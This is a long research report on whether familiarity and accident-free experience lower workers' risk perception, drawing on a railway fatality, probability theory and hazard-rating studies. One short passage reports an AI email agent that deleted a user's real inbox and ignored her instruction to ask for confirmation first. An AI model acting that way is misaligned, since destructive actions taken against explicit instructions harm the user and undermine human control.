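# Familiarity and habituation as causes of lowered risk perception among people who work with hazards

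## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

In this report, practitioners are people whose work regularly exposes them to something that could do great harm. They include miners who work under rock, shunters who couple railway wagons, and nuclear reactor operators, as well as lenders who risk large losses and engineers who run AI systems that could fail and cause damage. Many people who study or teach safety believe that practitioners come to fear their hazard less because they have met it so often without harm. Even if this is true, their calm could come from knowledge or from complacency.

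The claim is meant to explain deaths like that of a 51-year-old man on 8 April 2020 near Roade, in Northamptonshire, where he was in charge of work on a cutting beside the West Coast main line. He had worked on the railway since at least 2004, with a break of about six years, and had long held a certificate as a Controller of Site Safety. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Track worker struck by train near Roade, Northamptonshire* (2021) reconstructs his last minutes. At 10:49 he confirmed to the signaller that he was in a position of safety and would stay there, and handed the line back for trains to use. Less than three minutes later he was walking between the rails with his back to a passenger train travelling at 90 mph. When the driver sounded the horn, the man raised his right arm, the standard sign that a track worker has heard, but did not turn round. The driver did not recognise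 the emergency until it was too late because the man had raised his arm, and the train killed him.

Colleagues told the investigators that he had a habit of walking between the rails, and that they had challenged him before for acknowledging trains without looking at them. The investigators wrote that he had apparently become "habituated to warnings from approaching trains", but they could not determine why. He had been involved in a very serious railway accident some years earlier and found it hard to talk about, so the explanation may not be simply that he had heard a great many horns and come to no harm.

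The claim is that repeated safe exposure to a hazard lowers perceived risk. Safe exposure is contact with a hazard that ends without harm. Perceived risk is how dangerous a person judges something to be, expressed as a probability, a rating or a ranking. Workplace researchers often split that judgement into how frequent and how severe the harm is, as in *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*. Because the claim is causal, it implies that the same worker in the same job would think the job more dangerous if he had met the hazard fewer times.

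Shawn Galloway, who runs the consultancy ProAct Safety, gave an everyday version of the claim in Safety+Health's *Combating complacency*. A worker opens a valve by pulling the wrench towards his own face, and because he has done it that way for years without getting hurt, it seems safe to him. *Risk Perception* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, puts the claim more formally, saying that people are more likely to underestimate a risk after long voluntary exposure to it. Its industrial evidence is Zimolong's 1985 work on shunters, miners, and forest and construction workers. Compared with accident statistics, these workers greatly underestimated the risk of their own most common tasks, but tended to overestimate the risk of their fellow workers' obviously dangerous tasks. The claim predicts this difference, since people get the most practice at their own common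 tasks. But the same difference would appear if people simply feel safer when they are the ones in control.

### What may fall with exposure

At Roade three things seem to have gone wrong together. The man underestimated the danger, telling two colleagues at 10:46 to expect the next train in about fifteen minutes. His response to the horn had shrunk to a raised arm. He had also dropped a precaution by walking on an open line with no protection. The estimated probability of harm, the fear or attention that a hazard arouses, and the precautions a person takes can each fall without the others, but a phrase like "he had stopped fearing trains" combines all three.

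People's fear of a hazard often doesn't match their estimate of the risk. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between how much people worried and how large they rated the risk, even when both questions concerned the same hazard. Fear also seems to affect behaviour independently of the estimate. Helweg-Larsen et al. (2022), in *The interplay between cognitive and affective risks in predicting COVID-19 precautions*, cite earlier work in which fear of COVID-19 predicted precautions even after accounting for people's risk estimates and political attitudes, and another study in which feelings about the risk of flu predicted vaccination better than estimates did. These findings concern illness among the public and may not apply to work in a quarry. If they do, a quarry worker who still knows the correct accident rate might take fewer precautions because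 it no longer frightens him.

Precautions can also survive the loss of fear. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives the example of a cotton mill worker who trims threads with a sharp knife. She learns from the start to cut away from the hand that holds the thread, and the habit then protects her whether or not she thinks about the blade. In some chemical plants and refineries, nearly everyone wears the required protective equipment. According to the article, perceived risk is probably not the main reason; companies enforced the rule until it became routine. The article also quotes the safety researchers Hale and Glendon, who call constant consciousness of danger "a reasonable definition of paranoia". On this view, it is normal for a skilled worker to feel no fear during routine work.

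Precautions can also fall for reasons unrelated to perceived risk. The Roade project was running late, and the investigators thought that the man's enthusiasm to keep it moving might have led him to depart from the rules. He may also have believed that walking between the rails was safer than crossing a work site full of things to trip over. If so, he had both dangers in mind and compared them, perhaps wrongly.

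Investigators use the word "habituation" more broadly than researchers who study learning, for whom it means that a response weakens when its stimulus recurs without consequence. The review *Habituation to pain* quotes a definition by Rankin and colleagues (2009) that excludes any weakening due to tired senses or muscles, and adds that the response recovers over time. This recovery helps distinguish a habituated response from a changed belief. After two weeks' holiday, a worker might well startle at the horn again, but the break would give them no reason to revise their estimate of the accident rate.

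Safety researchers do not always use "habituation" in this sense. Kim and Ahn (2020), in *Using a Virtual Reality-based Experiment Environment to Examine Risk Habituation*, define "risk habituation" as a tendency to underestimate a risk after repeated exposure to similar hazardous situations. This definition combines the belief and the response in one term, so a worker who ignores an alarm automatically counts as misjudging the danger. Below, habituation means only the weakened response.

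### Contact and knowledge

Familiarity can mean frequent contact with a hazard or knowledge of how it works and what it does. A cleaner in a chemical plant may have worked around the tanks for twenty years with little idea of what is in them, while a toxicologist may understand the substance thoroughly without ever having been near a large quantity of it.

The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman makes a related distinction in *Managing risk familiarity* (2013), between familiarity with an overall situation and familiarity with the risk itself. He argues that familiarity with the situation calms people, which is why companies give neighbours tours of their plants. A visitor sees the pipes and meets the engineers but probably learns little about how often the pipes leak, so if the visitor goes home less worried, it is mostly because of contact with the plant and its staff.

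Length of service is the obvious measure of exposure in a survey, but it also reflects knowledge, because people who stay in a job usually learn about it. Sjöberg and his colleagues found in several studies that what people knew about a risk correlated with how large they judged it to be. A veteran's low estimate of risk could therefore come from what she has learned about the machine rather than from her thousands of uneventful shifts.

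### Learning or bias

If safe exposure does lower perceived risk, the reason could be either learning or bias. If it is learning, newcomers start out overestimating the danger, treat each uneventful day as a little evidence of safety, and end up near the true risk. If it is bias, practitioners mistake the absence of accidents so far for the absence of danger, and their estimate falls below the true risk. The bias would be worst for rare catastrophes, which most people never experience in their careers. Perceived risk falls in both cases, so a study that shows only the fall cannot distinguish between them. That requires comparing the final estimate with the true risk, and using probability theory to work out how much an accident-free record should have changed the estimate.

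Economists who study dangerous jobs have tended to favour the learning reading. In *Job Safety*, Viscusi reports that among 496 workers, 24% of those in the safest industries called their job dangerous, compared with 100% of those in the most dangerous industries. Daily contact with hazards had evidently not persuaded workers in the most dangerous industries that they were safe. But a worker can call a job dangerous and still put the chance of death at a tenth of its real value, so Viscusi's figures are compatible with Zimolong's. Workers may rank jobs in roughly the right order but underestimate how risky they are.

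Practitioners can also learn accurately and still go wrong if conditions then change. The man at Roade expected the next train at about 11:01. That would have been right the week before, but two days earlier the train company had brought in a new timetable with departures ten minutes earlier. He apparently kept his old expectation even though he had taken control of the line twelve times under the new timetable, and on about six of those occasions the signaller had asked for it back sooner than he may have been used to.

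A software case follows the same pattern. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, had an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its user's behalf) handle email in a test inbox for weeks. When she then used it on her real inbox, it deleted the contents and ignored her instruction to ask for confirmation first (Goldman, 2026). Yue said that weeks of success in the test inbox had made her overconfident (*Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, International Business Times UK, 2026). This is one person's explanation after the event. Those weeks were evidence of how the agent behaved in the test inbox, but the mistake was to assume that it would behave the same way in an inbox where conditions were different.

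### Other reasons for practitioners to perceive little risk

Practitioners might see less danger than outsiders do even if safe exposure had no effect on anybody. The most troublesome rival explanation is selection, meaning who enters the job and who stays. People who are terrified of heights seldom become scaffolders. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, describe workers who accept jobs without fully understanding the risks, learn about those risks from experience, and quit if the experience is bad enough given the wage. In an article for the Cato Institute, Viscusi linked a third of all resignations in manufacturing to this process.

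In a hypothetical group of 100 recruits, half rate the job's danger at 8 out of 10 and half at 4, for an average of 6. Over the next few years, 40 of those who answered 8 resign, but only 10 of those who answered 4 do. The remaining 10 people at 8 and 40 at 4 have an average rating of 4.8. Anyone who compared these veterans with a new intake would find that experience goes with lower perceived risk, even though no one had changed their mind.

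Skill is another possible explanation for lowered risk perception. An expert with a chainsaw is less likely to lose a leg than a beginner, so if each rates the danger to themselves, the expert's lower rating may be correct. A sense of control is different from skill, because people can feel more in control than they are. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites work by Rumar (1988), who found that drivers usually see little risk in driving because they believe in their own ability to stay in control and are accustomed to the risk. Rumar's explanation therefore includes both a sense of control and the effect of exposure.

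Pay can also change beliefs. In a model by the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens, as summarised by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), workers take a hazardous job for its higher wage, feel uncomfortable about the choice, and relieve the discomfort by coming to believe that the job is not hazardous. They then see no reason to buy safety equipment. This process does not depend on how many days pass without an accident. If the model is right, perceived risk should fall soon after someone takes the job, and a decade without accidents should lower it little further. Benefits other than wages may have a similar effect. Sandman observes that a controversial plant's nearest neighbours are often less alarmed than people who live further away. He attributes this to their familiarity with the plant, and adds that they often get more of its benefits.

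Loyalty to the organisation may also lower risk perception. In *Risk Perception Among Nuclear Power Plant Personnel*, Kivimäki and Kalimo (1993) surveyed 428 employees of a nuclear power plant and found that they thought a serious nuclear accident less likely than the general public did. Employees who thought an accident more likely were also less committed to the organisation. In *Perceived Nuclear Risk, Organizational Commitment, and Appraisals of Management*, which used a sample of the same size, Kivimäki, Kalimo and Salminen (1995) found that perceived safety was higher among employees who trusted top management more. These correlations don't establish whether loyal staff play down the danger, staff who judge the plant safe find it easier to be loyal, or a well-run plant earns both the trust and the low estimate of risk.

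Most of the rival explanations involve factors that, like exposure, grow with time in the job. Veterans have had more safe days than recruits, but they are also more skilled and have had longer to grow attached to the firm, and the more frightened among their colleagues have already left. A survey that compares veterans with recruits on a single day measures the combined effect of these differences, which can go in either direction. *Risk Perception and Occupational Accidents* reports that, among 221 gas station workers in southern Brazil, those with less time on the job perceived more risk. *Occupational risk perception of construction workers* reports the opposite pattern, with more seniority among workers who considered injury a real risk, though the link was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other factors.

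Causation can also run in reverse, with precautions lowering perceived risk. Brewer, Weinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Risk Perceptions and Their Relation to Risk Behavior*, followed people over time to see who got a new vaccine. Those who felt at greater risk beforehand were more likely to get it, and afterwards they reasonably felt safer. A survey taken only afterwards would have made it look as if feeling at risk discourages people from protecting themselves. Similarly, a roofer may report little danger because he always clips on his harness.

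### Which designs can show what

To test the causal claim well, researchers would follow the same practitioners through a series of safe exposures and compare them with similar people who had no such series. They would also need to know the true risk to tell whether lowered risk perception reflects learning or bias. Researchers can't randomly assign miners to ten years of accident-free work underground, so each kind of study provides only part of this evidence.

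Probability theory comes first because it determines how much reassurance an accident-free record justifies. Next come studies in which people rate many hazards. These test whether people see less risk in hazards they know well, and whether that pattern holds independently of dread, the gut-level fear that such studies measure as a separate factor. But they compare hazards with one another, so they provide little evidence of how one person's perception changes. Surveys of workers follow. They cover people who actually work with hazards, but every rival explanation above could also explain their results.

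Laboratory experiments can test the rival explanations. The experimenter sets the true odds and controls how many harmless outcomes each participant meets, and can therefore detect both a causal effect and an error in perceived risk, though the stakes are small and the histories short. Experiments on attention do the same for responses to repeated hazards and warnings. Accident investigations, like the one at Roade, show what practitioners believed and did when the stakes were real. Because they begin with a disaster, they leave out everyone who took the same risks and came to no harm. Natural experiments come closer to a fair comparison in the field, since a disaster may strike some lenders or householders and spare others for reasons unconnected with their beliefs. But they mostly show how people react when a safe run ends, so the effect of the run itself has to be inferred. The evidence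 on engineers who work with AI systems comes last; it is the newest, and includes direct records of what people do when an agent repeatedly asks permission to act.

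## What an accident-free record should teach, according to probability theory

Suppose a worker has done a dangerous task 1,000 times and never had an accident. Each time counts as one trial, whether the task is an underground shift, a flight or a surgical operation. To work out how far her perceived risk should have fallen, assume for now that every trial has the same chance of an accident, p, and that the outcome of one trial does not affect the next.

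If a worker has a probability p of an accident on each trial, and the trials are independent, her chance of getting through n trials safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 100, her chance of completing 1,000 trials unharmed would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 20,000, so after 1,000 safe trials she can all but rule out that rate. But she would have a clean record about 90% of the time if the rate were 1 in 10,000, and about 99.9% of the time if it were 1 in 1,000,000. She can therefore barely use her record to tell these two rates apart, although one is a hundred times the other.

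She can also ask how high the accident rate could be before her record became surprising. Statisticians often call a result surprising if its probability is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, gives the 95% upper bound on the chance of an accident per trial after n independent trials without one. For 1,000 trials, the bound is about 3 in 1,000, or 1 in 333.

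In medicine, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) offered the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can exclude only complication rates above about 3%. Before the Challenger disaster, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, a record that excluded only loss rates above about 12% per flight.

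The rule-of-three bound is easy to mistake for a best guess. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, warns that the rule can make a side effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the apparently cautious bound as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, lower than the 5.3% given by their best estimate of that rate, 1 in 14,000.

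### From a bound to an estimate

To get a best guess of her accident rate, the worker can use Bayes' rule. She starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to each possible rate, multiplies each weight by the chance of her record at that rate, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The simplest prior is uniform and treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n clean trials, the weight on each rate p is then proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. Her estimate is the weighted average of p, which is the integral of p(1 − p)ⁿ divided by the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ. The first integral equals 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and the second 1/(n + 1), so the estimate is 1/(n + 2). After 1,000 clean trials it is 1 in 1,002, about a third of the upper bound. Under the same prior, her chance of getting through another 1,000 trials unharmed is only about 50%.

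A uniform prior is unrealistic for a real job, though, because it implies that the worker expected an accident on half of all trials before her first shift, and nobody would take such a job. Winkler and colleagues also point out that statisticians have several priors meant to express ignorance, and that these give very different estimates when there have been no accidents. One common alternative would halve the worker's estimate to about 1 in 2,000. Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on what is already known. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-rays has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent caused about 15 per 10,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk. If doctors initially expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and almost certainly no more than five times as risky, their estimate after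 the 167 patients is about 0.02%.

The prior matters just as much for the worker. Suppose she starts by giving equal weight to accident rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. On her first day, her average estimate is about 1 in 300. After 1,000 accident-free trials, she has almost ruled out the highest rate, and her estimate is about 1 in 21,000. Her perceived risk has fallen seventyfold, and the evidence justifies the whole drop. But the relative weights of the other two rates have barely moved, from 50:50 to about 52:48 in favour of the lower one. Another 1,000 accident-free trials would lower her estimate by less than 6%.

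With the uniform prior, the first thousand cut the estimate from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,002, while the second thousand would only halve it. Under both priors, most of the reassurance should come early. A veteran whose perceived risk keeps falling steeply after years of uneventful work is probably responding to something other than the evidence in her record. Her estimate alone would not show this, since 1 in 21,000 could be reasonable or recklessly low depending on what she had good reason to believe at the start.

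### What other people's records add

A hundred workers with 1,000 trials each have 100,000 trials in total. If none has had an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate falls from 1 in 333 to about 1 in 33,000, and together they can tell apart two rates that none could tell apart alone.

| True accident rate | Chance that one worker has a clean record (1,000 trials) | Chance that all 100 workers have clean records (100,000 trials) |
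|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 90% |

If 100 workers each perform a task 1,000 times, and the accident rate is 1 in 10,000, the group should expect about ten accidents. About 90 of the workers would still have clean records. A worker who relied only on personal experience would therefore most likely miss a danger that was obvious from the group's accident book.

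Software is a more extreme case. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A user with one machine will almost certainly never encounter a given fault of this kind, but the users of 5,000 machines running all year should together encounter it about once a year.

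Pooling has limits too. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate from failure-free flying alone would take at least three billion hours. The fleet would need a thousand years to accumulate those hours if each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year.

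### When a clean record is worth less than it seems

This arithmetic assumes that the hazard stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that engineers could not use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another. The same limit applied to Summer Yue's weeks of success with an AI agent in a test inbox and to the Roade track worker's knowledge of the old timetable. Even a repair can make an old record less relevant, because it may introduce a fault worse than the one it removes.

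When software fails a test and is repaired, it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and to assume that the repair changed nothing, than to start a new count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites this result from Littlewood and Wright (1997) and discusses the temptation to start over. The same temptation arises after a workplace accident and a repair, and factories restart the count on boards that show the number of days since the last injury.

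Trials may also depend on one another. A miner who walks under the same stretch of roof 1,000 times in a dry summer has repeated much the same test and learned little about how the roof behaves after a wet winter. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two parameters, the failure rate p and the chance λ that a failure is immediately followed by another. When λ equals p, the trials are independent and the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, as before. When λ is 1, the first trial determines the outcome of all the others. The chance of a clean record is 1 − p however many trials there are, so 1,000 successes are no better evidence of safety than one.

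Their model changes what the worker can conclude from her record. If trials are independent, an accident rate of 1 in 100 has a 0.004% chance of producing that record. If λ is 0.9, so that failures come in runs averaging ten, the chance rises to about 36%, and if λ is 1, it is 99%. She could then no longer rule out the highest rate, even though her record and the overall accident rate would be the same as before. Dependence can also make pooled records less informative. If a hundred lenders all made their loans during one long boom, their clean records may provide little more evidence than one lender's.

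Harm can also go unnoticed or arrive late. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse events, and how many patients they studied for how long, whenever they claim that a treatment produced none. The same questions apply to accident-free records at work. If people notice only one in ten of the injuries that a chemical causes, the upper bound on the risk after 1,000 apparently clean trials is 3% rather than 0.3%. The diseases that asbestos causes usually take decades to appear, so a worker's first five healthy years with it are almost no evidence of safety.

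The most extreme disasters would leave no one to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate the rate of such disasters from Earth's history will underestimate it, because observers can exist only where no fatal disaster has happened. Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that long survival is strong evidence that such disasters are rare, and that this evidence cancels the supposed bias.

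Thomas does accept that ordinary survivorship bias is a real problem, and it is the more practical worry in a workplace. In his example, a man seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned almost nothing about the diet, because he would have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. A trainee who asks only veteran miners whether the roof of a mine is safe makes the same mistake. The trainee would learn more by finding out what happened to everyone hired in a given year.

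### The hot stove effect

People can also overestimate a risk if an early injury makes them stop, because they then never collect the evidence that would show them the true rate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that jumps on a hot stove and afterwards avoids all stoves, including cold ones. People who underestimate a danger, by contrast, keep going and may discover their mistake.

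*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect can occur without any error of reasoning, or even complete avoidance. In its example, a learner draws payoffs from a bell-shaped distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two draws, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The ten extra draws dilute a good first impression, while a bad one mostly persists after a single extra draw. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time, even though the learner simply averages the results.

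Accident outcomes are more skewed than Denrell's payoffs, which changes who holds the mistaken belief. Suppose that the true accident rate is 1 in 100 and that each recruit completes ten trials. Those who have had an accident by then quit, and the rest go on to 1,000 trials. Just under a tenth of the recruits will quit, having experienced an accident rate at least ten times the true one. Most of the others will experience a rate close to 1 in 100. If everyone reported the rate they had experienced, the average would be about 1.9%, nearly double the true rate, because of the small group who quit.

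When practitioners see less danger than people who have left the job, it may be the leavers who are wrong. This explanation works best for harms common enough to correct the people who stay. At a rate of 1 in 100, experience will usually correct anyone who underestimates the danger, but at 1 in 10,000 most workers can underestimate it for all 1,000 trials without being corrected. The hot stove effect also works against people's tendency, when they choose from experience, to treat rare harms as rarer than they are.

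### When a lower estimate is correct

A railway shunter who worries about crushed fingers can learn a lot from her own record, because she couples wagons many times a day, an injury is immediate and hard to miss, and next week's wagons will be much like this week's. If she began by expecting one injury in every hundred couplings and has now done 1,000 without injury, she should lower her estimate considerably.

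A reactor operator can learn much less about the risk of a meltdown from 1,000 accident-free shifts. The meltdown rates that matter are far below 1 in 333 per shift, so the shifts would probably have been accident-free whether the plant was acceptably safe or a hundred times too dangerous. The shifts were also all at the same plant, with the same design and perhaps the same undiscovered fault.

Workers are right to lower their estimate of a risk after a run of safe trials when those trials resemble future ones and are close to independent, any harm would have appeared by now, and the record includes the people who were hurt or left. Even then, the number of trials limits how far the estimate should fall. Someone who knows nothing about a hazard except that n trials have passed safely has little basis for putting the risk per trial far below 1/n. A lower figure needs other evidence, such as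 an inspection of the machinery or industry-wide accident statistics.

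## Studies in which people rate many hazards

Since the 1970s, many psychologists have studied what people's sense of danger depends on by using the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate a long list of hazards on scales such as newness, control and dread, and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. If familiarity makes hazards seem safer, people should see less risk in the hazards they rate as old and well known.

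### The 1978 study and its replication

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues used a method that later studies followed. They recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and gave them a list of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged the benefits of each item and others judged the risk of dying from it. Those who judged risk ranked the items, gave the least risky one a score of 10, and scored the rest relative to it, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales.

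The researchers averaged the ratings across people, which gave nine mean scores for each hazard. Many of the scales were correlated. For instance, hazards that people rated as voluntary also tended to be rated as controllable and well known. Factor analysis replaces correlated scales with a few dimensions, each a weighted combination of the scales. A scale's weight on a dimension is called its loading and ranges from −1 to 1.

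Two dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation in the nine scales. One, now usually called unknown risk, was high for hazards that seemed new, involuntary, delayed in their effects, and poorly understood by scientists and by the people exposed. The other, now called dread risk, was high for hazards likely to kill. The names can mislead, because in 1978 the dread scale loaded about equally on both dimensions (0.67 on unknown risk and 0.60 on dread risk). Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) made the two factors famous with a map of 81 hazards rated on 18 characteristics. By then the dread factor combined dread with lack of control, catastrophic and fatal effects, and an unfair split of risks and benefits.

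Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with the same 30 items and almost the same wording. Their data came from 75 Americans recruited online in August 2013, 33 of whom judged risk. The ranking of the hazards by perceived risk had changed little in 35 years, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. Two factors again emerged and accounted for 84% of the variation, but the dread scale now loaded almost entirely on the dread factor.

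### Which qualities go with perceived risk

In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein analysed together the ratings of 95 people, who included students, members of a business club and the League members from the original study. The table gives the correlation of each scale with perceived risk across the 30 hazards. A positive figure means hazards with more of the named quality seemed riskier. Fox-Glassman and Weber's article repeats only six of the nine correlations from 1978, and the 2013 column is calculated from the mean ratings they published.

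| Quality of the hazard | League members, 1978 | 95 lay people, including the League members | Replication, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | −0.08 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Immediate in its effects | – | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Known precisely to those exposed | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Known precisely to science | – | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Controllable | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.16 |
| Old and familiar | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
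| Catastrophic | – | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Dreaded | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

If familiarity lowers perceived risk, hazards rated as more "old and familiar" or more "known precisely to those exposed" should be rated as less risky. The correlation between "old and familiar" and perceived risk was close to zero in the 1970s and weakly positive (0.28) in 2013, though with only 30 hazards the 2013 figure could easily be chance. The correlation for "known precisely to those exposed" was positive every time.

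Dread might be hiding an effect of familiarity, since new hazards could seem riskier because they are unfamiliar but also be dreaded less. The published 2013 figures allow a simple check. With dread held constant, the correlation between perceived risk and how old a hazard is rises to about 0.56, and the correlation between perceived risk and how well known it is to those exposed rises to about 0.70. So among hazards that people dreaded about equally, they tended to rate the older and better-known ones as riskier. For example, smoking and food preservatives scored 2.7 and 2.4 for dread. Participants thought smoking was much older and better known to those exposed, but they gave it a perceived risk of 56, compared with 17 for preservatives.

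The most likely reason is that smoking kills far more people. The participants were judging the risk of dying from an activity, and when an activity has been common for generations, people have had time to learn that it kills. If familiarity also lowers perceived risk, this would hide the effect in comparisons between hazards.

The result for newness changed when Fox-Glassman and Weber put all nine scales into one regression, which estimates the effect of each scale with the other eight held constant. A one-point shift towards newness then went with a perceived risk 14.4 points higher, as the familiarity claim would predict. But a one-point shift towards precise knowledge among those exposed went with a perceived risk 17.3 points higher, the opposite of what the claim would predict if familiarity means knowledge. Dread had no significant effect in this regression.

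These coefficients are uncertain because old hazards were nearly always well known too (the two scales correlated at 0.86). The regression can separate their effects only through the few hazards where the two ratings differ, and it uses nine scales to predict perceived risk for only 30 hazards. A simpler model with just the two factors explained 60% of the variation in perceived risk. In that model, people saw more risk in hazards that scored higher on dread and less risk in those that scored higher on the unknown factor.

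No comparable regression on newness exists for the 1970s data. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported that they could predict the League members' and students' risk judgements almost perfectly from dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and the raters' own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Newness and knowledge could therefore add little to the prediction. Experts' judgements closely followed annual deaths and were unrelated to any of the nine scales.

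The unknown factor matters more for how people interpret accidents. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students how much an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning that similar or worse ones might follow. Across 30 hazards, the answers correlated at 0.71 with the unknown factor and at 0.58 with the dread factor. In an earlier study, they had used a bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people as an example of an uninformative accident, and a steering failure in a new car model that kills three as an example of an informative one. People might therefore learn less from accidents involving a familiar hazard, even if they never rate it as safe. If practitioners do the same, an operator who thinks a plant is well understood could treat a small leak as bad luck when it is a sign of a fault.

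### Thirty-five years of growing familiarity

The two studies also allow a crude comparison over time. Between 1978 and 2013, the average rating of the 30 hazards moved towards "old", from 4.41 to 5.33 out of 7, and participants also credited exposed people with more precise knowledge of the risks. Average dread barely changed, from 2.85 to 2.84, although it should have fallen if hazards become less frightening as a society gets used to them.

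Nuclear power is one example of this. In 1978 it was an outlier on both the dread and unknown factors. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of 30 hazards on the unknown factor, but people still dreaded it more than any of the others and rated its risk second only to that of handguns.

Participants in 2013 were more tolerant of the hazards than those in 1978. They said that the hazard should be safer in about a quarter of their judgements, compared with half in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that people had got used to these activities and that many of the activities had become safer. They warn that the two groups of participants differed and were both small. The comparison shows that hazards can become more familiar without becoming less dreaded on average. It can't rule out an effect of familiarity on dread, because events such as widely reported shootings and plane crashes might have cancelled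 out that effect.

### What the dread scale measures

The wording of the dread scale makes it a poor test of whether familiarity reduces dread. Participants had to say whether each risk was one "that people have learned to live with and can think about reasonably calmly", or one for which people have great dread "on the level of a gut reaction". The first description, at the low end of the scale, combines familiarity with calm, because people who have learned to live with a risk have had time to get used to it. A participant who thinks of car crashes as a normal part of life has a reason to choose the low end even if crashes terrify her.

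The newness scale has a similar problem. Participants rated whether risks were "new and novel ones, or old and familiar ones", so they had no way to rate a risk as old but unfamiliar, such as avalanches for someone who has never lived near mountains. Someone who reads both scales literally will tend to give familiar hazards low dread ratings, because both partly measure whether people are used to the hazard.

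*Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993) reanalysed a larger set of ratings, which Slovic and his colleagues had collected from 175 people, using 84 of the original 90 hazards. When newness was the only predictor, hazards rated as newer were also rated as more dreaded and, less strongly, as riskier. The standardised coefficients, which here equal simple correlations, were 0.42 for dread and 0.23 for risk in absolute value. The dread scale's wording overlaps with newness, which may have inflated the stronger correlation, though new hazards may also simply be more frightening.

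Both links almost disappeared once Gregory and Mendelsohn accounted for other qualities of the hazards, such as expected deaths, benefits, threats to future generations and the potential for catastrophe. Nuclear reactors, for example, were a new technology in the 1970s, and people feared that reactors could harm their grandchildren. That fear alone could explain why they dreaded reactors more than bicycles, even if a lifetime of seeing bicycles had not calmed them.

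The overlap in wording did not always produce a strong link: newness and dread correlated at only 0.19 in the 2013 replication. But because of the overlap, even a strong correlation would be weak evidence that exposure reduces fear. It would be better to ask people how frightened they are separately from how long they have lived with the hazard.

### From a pattern across hazards to a change in one person

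Even with a perfect measure of dread, a correlation between newness and dread across hazards would not show that exposure to a hazard reduces dread of it. Suppose that a new reactor operator, a veteran operator with 20 years in the control room and a shopkeeper each rate the dread of bicycles at 2 and of nuclear power at 6. All three also say that bicycles are old and nuclear power is new. Newness then correlates perfectly with dread across the two hazards. But the veteran dreads nuclear power as much as the other two do, so exposure has made no difference, and the correlation comes entirely from the difference between bicycles and reactors.

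Conversely, years of safe shifts might halve a reactor worker's fear of reactors without changing the average rating of nuclear power, because few of the raters are such workers. The 1978 participants rated firefighting and police work, but the researchers did not recruit them for experience in either job. None of the nine scales measured how often the rater had encountered a hazard. The scale that included "known precisely to those exposed" measured the rater's opinion of what other people know.

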